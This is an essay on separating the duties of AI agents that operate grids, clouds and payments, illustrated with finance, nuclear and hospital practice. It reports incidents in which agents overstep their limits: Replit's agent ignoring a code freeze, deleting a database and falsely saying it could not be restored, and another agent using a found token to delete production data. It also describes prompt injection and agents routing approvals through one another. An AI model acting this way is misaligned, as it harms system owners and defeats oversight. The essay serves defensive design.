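# Separation of duties among AI agents that operate critical infrastructure

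## What separation of duties is and what operating agents do

Separation of duties is a rule that splits the permissions for a sensitive action among different parties so that none of them can complete it alone. For example, a bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two people both give the correct command. Saltzer and Schroeder used both examples in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) to explain a design principle for computers that they called "separation of privilege". They argued that once different parties hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can compromise what the lock protects.

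In 1987 Clark and Wilson made separation of duties one of two main defences against fraud and error in commercial computing. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, in which different people order the goods, match the invoice to the order, confirm that the goods arrived and authorize payment. A clerk who could do all of this could pay for an order that never existed. Clark and Wilson also made an argument that bears directly on machinery. A computer normally has no sensors with which to compare its records with the physical world, so a firm makes that comparison indirectly, by giving different steps to different people.

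AI agents have made the rule topical again. An agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. Such systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure", according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The owner sets a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and grants permissions. The agent then works without continuous human intervention, and some agents create further agents for parts of the job. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide whether to give one agent every permission the work needs or divide the permissions among several parties.

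### What an operating agent does

An agent operating a power grid, a cloud service or a factory follows much the same steps. It reads the state of the system, diagnoses what is wrong, proposes a change, gets approval, executes the change and verifies the result. In a cloud service, the agent might read error rates and logs, conclude that the newest software release uses up the available memory, propose returning to the previous release, run the deployment tool once someone agrees, and check whether the errors stop. In a factory, it acts through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. It might read a fast-rising tank level, suspect a stuck outlet valve and propose slowing the inlet pump. An engineer can usually reinstall an old software release within minutes, but if the tank overflows, verifying the result comes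 too late to prevent the damage.

Electric utilities still mostly use AI for work that doesn't directly control equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance prioritization and demand forecasting among the applications. It also quotes an expert who doubts that the typical utility could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why. But utilities' use of AI is moving towards live operation. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

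### An overloaded feeder and a crew on the line

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to customers. Two neighbouring feeders often meet at a tie switch, which is normally open so that each feeder runs from its own substation. Closing the tie switch lets one feeder supply part of the other. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes how, after a fault, automatic equipment opens the switches on both sides of the damaged stretch and then closes the tie switch, so that customers beyond the damage draw power from the neighbouring feeder.

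Suppose that on a hot afternoon the north feeder carries more current than its rating allows. An agent proposes an ordinary remedy. It would close the tie to the south feeder and then open a switch halfway along the north feeder, so that the customers at the far end draw from the south feeder instead. A crew is repairing the last stretch of the south feeder, right beside the tie. That stretch is dead, but the agent's model of the network still shows it as live. Closing the tie would send power from the north feeder into the line the crew is working on.

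American utilities have a procedure against this, which is described in the *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Qualified staff work with the system operator in the control centre to open, disable and tag every source that could send power to the line, including backfeed from another direction. The system operator also sets remote-controlled switches to local control. Field workers then test the line and connect protective grounds. The line stays out of service until the person in charge of the crew has moved the workers clear, had the grounds removed and released the line to the system operator.

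A tie in local control does not respond to commands from the control centre, so the agent's proposal would have no effect if everyone followed the procedure. The example therefore assumes that somebody overlooked this tie, so it still responds to remote commands.

### One agent or several roles

An integrated agent plans, decides and executes with one set of permissions. One of the most common designs of this kind is ReAct, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes as a loop of thought, action and observation. The model writes down what to do next, does it, reads the result and starts again. In the tie-switch case, the agent that worked from the wrong network model would also send the command.

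The divided design gives these steps to separate roles. A planner proposes an action but cannot carry it out. An approver allows or refuses it. The approver may be a person, a model or a rule-based gate, which is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules without using an AI model. An executor carries out approved actions but cannot approve its own. An auditor reviews the record afterward. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses the same four roles, with a rule-based gate as approver, for agents that run commands on a computer. A utility might assign permissions for the tie switch as follows.

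| Permission | Integrated agent | Planner | Approver | Executor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read measurements and the network model | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Read the crew's clearance record | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Write a switching order | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Approve a switching order | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Send the command to the switch | yes | no | no | only for an approved order | no |
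| Review the full record of actions | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Del Rosario and colleagues would go further on two of these rows. They think a planner may need no tools at all, and that an executor should hold only the tool for its current step, so that an executor doing a calculation cannot send an email. The advice about executors applies to a grid, but the advice about planners applies less well because a planner that cannot read measurements has nothing to diagnose.

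The literature uses the word "verifier" for two different jobs, which can mislead anyone comparing designs. The verifier of Del Rosario and colleagues inspects the plan before the executor begins, so it is an approver. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how well agents coordinate when each has a restricted role, the verifier has read-only access and judges whether the executor completed the task correctly. It can return a verdict of "fail" and send the executor back to work. This check is useful for software in a test workspace, but it happens too late to stop an executor from closing a switch.

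Waiting for a separate approver also takes time. The U.S. Department of Energy studied 266 restoration operations between April 2013 and March 2014. Fully automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more. Automatic operations cut the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, compared with about 35% for validated ones. Some of that gap is probably due to the measure, which counts only interruptions longer than five minutes, so the time spent on validation can determine whether an interruption is counted. Still, human approval does delay restoration, which is one reason to consider using a program as the approver.

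### Counting the parties

"No single party" is loose enough to hide a good deal. Li and colleagues give an exact version. Let $P$ be the set of permissions that a task needs. A $k$-party rule holds if no group of fewer than $k$ parties together holds all of $P$:

$$\text{for every group } G \text{ with } |G| < k, \quad \bigcup_{u \in G} \text{permissions}(u) \not\supseteq P$$

Their purchasing example shows why the word "together" is needed. Alice may confirm deliveries and authorize payments, Bob may place orders and record invoices, and Carl may place orders. Nobody holds all four permissions, so a two-party rule is satisfied. A three-party rule fails, because Alice and Bob can complete the whole purchase between them. Checking a large organisation for such groups can be very hard in the worst case (Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete), but the difficulty grows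 with $k$. A two-party rule only requires checking each party in turn to see whether it holds every permission.

In the tie-switch case, $P$ contains the permissions to write the order, approve it and send the command. The integrated agent holds all three, so a single party has all the permissions in $P$. With the permissions in the table, the planner, approver and executor each hold one, so a three-party rule is satisfied.

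That count is right only if the equipment requires all three. If the switch accepts any command sent with the executor's credential, approved or not, the executor needs only permission to send and can close the tie alone, however many approvers the design document lists. For this reason, *Proof of Execution* (2026), a proposal for verifying what agents did, requires every action with effects to pass through a single authoritative gateway. It warns that without structural separation, the planner silently becomes the executor and the only evidence for the record is the record itself.

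Credentials can also make a system appear to have more separate parties than it does. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence the unit of accountability. The system treats several individuals who use one principal as a single party. So three agents named planner, approver and executor that log in with one shared credential count as one party. Each can do whatever the credential allows, and no one can tell from the log which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate wants each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys, and warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share. One agent that can read the key files of three principals is also a single party.

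A user can also get around separation of duties by performing conflicting duties at different times. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. A rule that forbids anyone to use two conflicting roles in one session fails in a similar way, because the same user can end the session and open another. This is easy with agents, since an operator can start the same agent as planner in one session and as approver in the next. The system can prevent this by keeping a history of each order and barring whoever wrote the order from approving it.

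Lastly, someone can change the permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that whether a user can reach a file also depends on whether that user can change the list of people allowed to reach it, and then on who can change the right to change that list. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, lets an agent issue permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) keeps the approval policies in a store that agents cannot write to and requires two people to sign any policy before it takes effect.

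### Principles that resemble it

Official control catalogues list separation of duties alongside several other safeguards, and people often confuse them. The closest is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as every program and user operating with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent whose whole job is to operate one tie switch, and which has access to nothing else, meets that standard but can still energize the crew's line alone. Conversely, a planner and an approver might both have access to every customer's billing file, which neither needs, but operating the tie would still require both of them.

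Redundancy means having a spare that can do the whole job. A utility with a backup control centre can keep working if the main one burns down, but a single party could close the tie from either centre. Del Rosario and colleagues say that a verifier introduces "a form of redundancy and cross-checking", but only the cross-checking is separation of duties. A second agent that can also send the command adds redundancy, but it is a check only if its refusal stops the command.

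Defence in depth means overlapping safeguards, so that the failure of one is not fatal. The line crew is protected by disconnected power sources, tags, a voltage test and grounds. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for separate functions as part of defence in depth, which is reasonable because an independent approver adds a layer. But one party can still control all the layers. An agent might have a filter on its inputs, a log and a sandbox, which limits its access to files, networks or equipment and is enforced from outside the agent. If the agent also holds an administrator account that can switch off all three, it can do harm without anyone's cooperation.

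Plain division of labour is the arrangement most easily mistaken for separation of duties, because the two look identical in a diagram. Many systems use an expensive reasoning model to plan and a cheaper model, or ordinary code, to carry out the steps. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this partly because it is faster and costs less. But if the executor runs every plan it receives, the planner has as much power as an integrated agent. Having one agent forecast the load, another draft the switching order and a third send it does not separate duties if none of them can refuse.

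### What would keep the tie open

An integrated agent would have to stop itself, so it would need access to the crew's clearance record and would have to check it before every switching action and interpret it correctly. The alternative is a barrier outside the agent's control, such as a tie switch set to local control. A field worker then holds one of the necessary permissions, so the design is no longer integrated for that switch.

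In the divided design, the approver needs to check the clearance record itself rather than rely on the planner's summary. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* puts a rule-based gate between the agents and their actions, but notes that an agent that falsifies the context it sends obtains a "deterministic and false verdict". The approval must also name the exact action. *L3M* describes a pattern in which no party both writes a program and runs it, and the approval identifies the program byte for byte. The equivalent for a grid would be an order that names a specific switch, a specific operation and a short time window. The executor should reread the clearance record just before it sends the command, since a crew can start work between approval and execution.

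How much these measures help depends on why the agent proposed closing the tie. It may have made an honest mistake, as in the example, where it relied on an outdated network model. An approver that reads the clearance record directly will catch this. An approver that relies on the same outdated model may well repeat the mistake, which is why Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the approver a different prompt, persona or model. Whether that is enough needs to be tested.

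Or someone may have manipulated the agent through text from outside, which is called prompt injection. The notes on a maintenance ticket might contain a planted sentence saying that the crew has gone home and the tie is safe to close. Del Rosario and colleagues defend against such attacks by having the planner finish its plan before the system reads any untrusted material, so that a planted instruction cannot add a step. An operating agent can use that defence only in part, because its work begins with reading the state of the system. If the approver is a model that reads the same ticket, the planted sentence can manipulate it too. A rule-based gate that looks only at the clearance record never processes that sentence, so the attacker would have to falsify the record itself.

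The hardest case is an agent that pursues an aim of its own, even an ordinary one. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. It also notes that some AI systems have provided false information or hidden their intentions. An agent with a strong drive to clear overloads quickly might leave the crew out of its proposal. Unlike a mistake, which stays the same when an approver refuses it, such an agent can reword the request, look for a more lenient approver or seek a change in its permissions. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through one another. The $k$-party rule does not prevent this, because it only fixes how many parties must take part. Three agents with separate credentials can still close the tie if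 all three go along with it.

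## How people divide duties in finance, nuclear plants and grid control rooms

Two people with separate keys can also approve each other's actions when they should refuse, and organisations faced this risk long before anyone ran AI agents. Finance departments' procedures guard mainly against theft by a colleague, while those in nuclear plants and grid control rooms guard mainly against an honest operator using the wrong valve or switch.

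### Entering and releasing a payment

Many companies set up their banking software so that a payment requires two people. A clerk enters the supplier's name, the account number and the amount, and attaches the invoice. The software holds the payment in a queue until a second employee, whose login can release payments but not enter them, compares the entry with the invoice and releases it. The bank then moves the money. If the clerk changes the account number after the release, the payment has to go back into the queue.

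Like the approver of a switching order, the second employee needs records that the first could not have written, such as a delivery note from the warehouse or a list of suppliers' account numbers that someone else maintains.

Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000, had neither a second person nor independent documents to check its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, who stole $53.7 million between 1990 and 2012. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, describes her method in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She moved money from several city accounts into a genuine development fund, and from there into the secret account. One day in September 2009 she gathered $350,000 this way and wrote a false invoice for a sewer project. She then used $225,000 of the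 money to cover a cheque for a horse.

Dixon did have auditors, but Crundwell also produced the records they examined. She made 159 fake invoices from the State of Illinois to make the transfers look legitimate. She collected the city's mail herself so that no one else would see the secret account's statements, and when she was away she asked a relative or a colleague to set her letters aside. In budget meetings she blamed the city's money shortage on the economy and late payments from the state. The scheme ended because she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave in 2011 on top of her four weeks of paid holiday. The employee who stood in for her asked for all the city's bank statements, found an account that the mayor had never heard of, and told him.

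Thefts that a two-person rule prevents leave no records to count, so the evidence comes from frauds that did occur. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The examiners blamed a lack of internal controls for a third of the cases and overrides of existing controls for another 19%. Losses rose steeply with the number of people involved in the fraud.

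| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower-quartile loss | Median loss | Upper-quartile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

At least two people took part in 49% of the known frauds, and the median loss with three or more was nearly six times the loss with one. ACFE plausibly suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls together, though a large theft may simply need more people, whatever controls the victim has. The 49% figure doesn't measure how often two-person rules fail, because some of the partners were suppliers or customers with no role in the victim's approvals, and many of the victims may not have had such a rule. The figures do show that collusion is common in fraud among people, so a designer shouldn't treat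 it as a remote possibility.

### Checking valves and breakers in nuclear plants

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, valves in the backup cooling water supply were in the wrong position. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this perhaps the most notorious example of staff error making an event worse. In 1980 the agency required plant owners to review their procedures and, where necessary, add independent verification when staff return equipment to service.

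The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the department's own nuclear and other facilities, describes the method in detail. The department has since archived the guide, but it explains unusually clearly why each step exists.

An operator sets a valve by following a written procedure. After the operator has left, a second qualified person goes through the same procedure, finds the valve by its label and tests its position by hand. The verifier always tries to turn the valve in the closed direction, because turning it the other way could open a closed valve far enough to release hazardous material into the pipe beyond it. If the valve moves slightly, it is open, and the verifier then puts it back.

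The delay and distance are deliberate because a verifier who watches the operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the handle will naturally assume the operator did everything correctly, even if the operator misread the label. The guide also tells verifiers to be wary of remote evidence. A control room indicator light may be faulty, and voltage on a circuit does not prove that a particular breaker is closed if the circuit has another supply.

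A verifier who finds a valve in the wrong position must not correct it. The verifier might be the one who is mistaken, so the verifier stops and tells a supervisor, who checks the valve and approves any change. Otherwise the verifier would be operating the valve with nobody checking the work.

This procedure doesn't strictly split control of the valve, since the operator can turn the wrong one without help. It works because a backup system usually stands idle for a while, which leaves time to find the error before anyone needs the water. But a misplaced jumper (a temporary electrical connection) can shut down critical equipment at once. For such tasks, the guide prescribes "concurrent dual verification", in which the operator and verifier separately identify the component and agree on the action before anyone touches it. The verifier then watches the operator carry it out. Only this version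 requires a second person's approval before the action, but it makes the verifier less independent.

The guide applies the same idea to calculations. During start-up, operators at two reactors found errors in their estimates of where the control rods would need to be. The department then required two independent calculations before start-up at every reactor. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must still work out its inputs separately, because running the program twice on the same wrong inputs would give the same wrong answer.

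The U.S. Department of Energy states in a guide that industry experience shows fewer unintended shutdowns and violations where staff double-check, but it gives no figures. The guide's central premise is that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, which is nearly true by definition. How often two people at work are actually independent is a separate question, which hospitals have measured better than power stations have.

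### Written switching orders on the grid

Control room staff take a line out of service by following a switching order, a numbered list of operations on named switches. One engineer writes the order. A second checks it against the network diagram and the record of crews at work. A dispatcher, who is responsible for the state of the whole network, then gives the steps to a field worker by radio or telephone, usually one at a time. The field worker repeats the instruction, finds the switch, checks its label against the order, operates the switch and reports back, and the dispatcher records the time. Names and details vary. SSEN's *Switching Schedules and Switching Log Books* (2023), a British network operator's procedure, provides for a written schedule of steps and a log book in which authorised staff record what they did in the field.

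The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) runs a large part of the transmission grid in the north-west of the United States. BPA (2022) forbids anyone to switch equipment that affects the power system without a dispatcher's permission. It also allows that authority to pass to a switchman, who operates the switches, so the same person can then both approve an action and carry it out. BPA's *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) gives dispatchers, who must hold a national certificate, authority to use their own judgement in carrying it out, so they can refuse a request.

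Here, the engineer who wrote the order to close the tie switch beside the repair crew might have relied on the outdated network model, but the checker and the dispatcher would each have a chance to notice the crew's clearance. If all three missed it, a field worker sent to close the switch by hand would find people working on the line. This last check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the network model or any other record. Remote control removes it, whether a dispatcher or an AI agent sends the command.

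The paperwork often falls short of the procedure. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, examined switching forms that utilities had submitted. Some had no space for the names of the dispatcher and the field worker, and some had nowhere to tick off a completed step. Others listed operations on several components in a single line, which makes it easier to miss one. Staff had made up for these problems by writing in the margins, most often adding the switchman's name. Without both names, there is no record that two people took part. EPRI's *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005) described switching safety as an ongoing concern for the industry, long after written orders had become normal practice.

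### When the second person already knows the answer

The best measurements of human double-checking come from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a child receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the syringe without hearing the first nurse's conclusions. In a primed check, the first nurse shares part of the answer, for instance by naming the drug and dose and asking the second nurse to confirm them.

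In 2016 seven trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. They recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. Except for timing errors, the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. This broad definition helps to explain why the error rates look alarming.

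Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and gave step-by-step instructions. Nurses carried out independent checks for 36 of these doses (1%), primed checks for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or A$2.7 million a year.

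We can conclude little about independent checks from this result, because 36 are too few to analyse. But it does show that people can follow a rule almost perfectly on paper while nearly always leaving out the independence that was supposed to make it work. The check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to check 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were about 29% lower with a check. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for because they feel unsure. But they also chose which doses to check, so the comparison cannot show why the error rate was lower.

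Other studies of nurses point to similar problems. In a randomised simulation with planted errors, double-checking helped, but most pairs still missed the errors. Of the pairs told to double-check, 7 of 21 found them, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to check singly. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped. All of them reached the simulated patient, 14 after nurses had checked the step containing the error and passed it.

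Nurses skip double-checks mostly for practical reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague made nurses less likely to follow the rule. A junior nurse may also hesitate to question a senior one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, traces primed checking to a requirement for two signatures, which nurses found a way to meet without taking the time for a second check.

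### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents need to know how much a second person's check reduces the chance of error. The standard method goes back to Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Suppose a checker working alone would fail with probability $N$. Once the first person has failed, the checker is more likely to fail, because whatever misled the first person may mislead the checker too. The method has five levels of dependence between the two people. The last column of the table assumes that the first person errs once in 100 tasks.

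| Dependence | Checker's failure rate after a first failure | With $N = 0.01$ | Errors that get past both, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | about 0.06 | about 6 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | about 0.15 | about 15 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | about 0.5 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

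$$P(\text{checker fails} \mid \text{first person failed}) = a + (1-a)N$$

Here $a$ is the degree of dependence, equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It can be read as the fraction of cases in which the checker is certain to repeat the failure, with the checker performing as usual in the rest. The checker's failure rate therefore can't fall below $a$, however careful the checker is. At high dependence ($a = 1/2$), making the checker ten times as reliable, with $N = 0.001$ instead of 0.01, lowers the rate only from 0.505 to 0.5005. Reducing the dependence to low ($a = 1/20$) with the original checker lowers it to about 0.06. A plant that wants fewer errors should usually work on keeping the checker independent before it looks for a better one.

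The formulas are more precise than the evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann chose the values of $a$ without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park's own first estimates come from students starting up a simulated reactor. For one pair of consecutive actions, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. For another pair, two students failed the first action and both failed the second, which gives 100%. The samples are tiny, and the same student performed both actions, so the estimates describe one person's successive errors rather than a colleague's check. Still, they suggest that the old values may be too low for some tasks.

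Results from the Sydney wards suggest the same thing for primed checks. Even at high dependence, a second nurse should catch about half of the first nurse's errors, and a fall in errors of that size would have been hard to miss. Part of the explanation may be that the second nurse had no chance to catch some errors, such as a wrong infusion rate set after the check.

### What keeps people honest, and what agents lack

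Independence protects against mistakes. Against a colleague who wants to cheat, separation relies on conditions that lie mostly outside the procedure itself.

Separation of duties works among people partly because the parties want different things. A field worker has a strong reason to refuse a dangerous switching order, since the worker or a friend may be touching the line. An employee who releases payments gains nothing from a false invoice unless the clerk who submitted it offers a share, which is risky because the employee may report the offer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its survey, and that more than half of those tips came from employees. Two AI agents built on the same model have no such difference by default. An operator can instruct one of them to be strict, but neither will be hurt if the line goes live or lose money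 if the payment is false.

Personal liability is the condition agents lack most completely. Crundwell was sentenced to 19 years and 7 months in prison. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. The threat is weaker for owners and executives, 12% of whom went unpunished, compared with 2% of ordinary employees. Nobody can fine or imprison an agent. The company that runs it bears the loss, so the company has a reason to choose its approving agent well, but the loss gives that agent no reason to refuse an improper request.

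Rotation and compulsory leave work because someone new sees the records. Only 27% of the organisations in ACFE's survey had such a policy. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at organisations without one, and their frauds lasted a median of 8 months instead of 12. The policy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. ACFE found lower losses with all 18 measures it examined, including employee support programmes, so well-run organisations may lose less anyway. Still, leave in Dixon exposed a fraud that two decades of audits had missed.

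An operator can impose the equivalent of a holiday on an agent by handing its work to another agent for a week. This would change little if the replacement were a copy of the same model, or a different model that started from the first agent's notes. Crundwell's stand-in found the secret account because she asked for every bank statement. Likewise, a replacement agent would need to read the original measurements and command logs.

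The operator of an AI system can withhold the planner's conclusion from the approver until the approver has reached its own. A hospital ward can't enforce this separation, because a nurse can always tell a colleague the answer, and on the Sydney wards nurses nearly always did.

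## Cloud incidents involving agents with unchecked production access

Software companies distinguish "production", the live systems and data that customers use, from the development copies where engineers test changes. An integrated agent that can change production can plan and carry out a deletion before anyone else sees the plan. In 2025 and 2026 this reportedly happened at Amazon Web Services, at a customer of the software platform Replit and at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

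### Amazon's Kiro agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its cloud from data centres in 39 geographic regions. In December 2025, customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their AWS spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

AWS did not publish its internal report, so the account of events comes from four unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them as saying that engineers "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". The agent, Amazon's own coding tool Kiro, chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, which retells the newspaper's account. This can be a sensible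 way to clear a fault in a test system, where customers don't notice the downtime.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, had the wrong settings, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual command. It added that the event affected a single service and prompted no customer inquiries. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS, and told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user configures it otherwise.

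Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion even if Kiro had attempted it. It is also right that tools without AI can cause this kind of damage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a cleanup job at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for other firms. The job was meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks and disrupted the service for six hours.

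But this argument shows only that the damage required the permission. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent also made a bad choice, so the incident counts against both the agent and its permissions. Giving a broad role to an agent is riskier than giving it to an ordinary program. Cloudflare's engineers could in principle have found their bug by running the job with an empty value, but no engineer could have tested Kiro's deletion step in advance, because Kiro chose it while it was working. Kiro's default setting doesn't settle the matter, because either someone had turned the authorization request off or an engineer approved the deletion.

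In response, Amazon added safeguards that include mandatory peer review for production access, a form of separation of duties that would apply equally to an engineer typing the command by hand. A blog post in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, claims that a human engineer's production changes normally needed a colleague's approval already, while Kiro's did not. A blog post is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, Amazon had a two-person rule that did not cover the agent.

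### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with it when the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and he recovered the data manually, though neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) reports how long this took.

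When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. This statement is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though many retellings repeat it as the explanation. The agent had just given a false account of the backups, and a model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it.

Replit then used one database for both development and live data, so an agent with permission to edit test records could also delete real ones. Lemkin hadn't realised this. His freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and it left the agent's permissions unchanged. SaaStr says that Replit's design at the time made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

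Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can read a copy. When the user publishes the app, changes to the development database's structure are still applied to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

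Replit therefore removed one permission and required approval for another. The approver needs some technical knowledge to be useful. For example, if the agent renames a column, the user has to confirm when publishing that the change is a rename, or the column's data is lost. Someone who chose Replit because they can't program may not understand the question.

### PocketOS and a token left on a laptop

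In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's post, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. On the user's machine it found a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the token as a simple domain key,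 but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

Railway's website already delayed every such deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and recovered all the data. Computing reports a 30-hour outage, while Hackread reports that Railway took more than 30 hours to give a clear answer about recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups.

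Abdelwahab partly blames the agent, arguing that a person knows the difference between production and a test system, while an agent often draws the distinction wrongly or not at all. This is plausible, but Railway has an interest in sharing the blame. The incident also shows how hard it is to know which permissions an agent holds. PocketOS never decided to let its agent delete live data. The agent gained that ability through a file it found, so a list of deliberately granted permissions would have omitted it.

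### Later cases

Similar reports continued in the second half of 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. This time the backups restored only part of the data. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

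Agents can also change systems that belong to someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded in August to news of an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. ASD advised people to review and approve what their agents do, but the removed customer had no say in how the user supervised the assistant. Only the booking system could have protected that customer, by rejecting the request.

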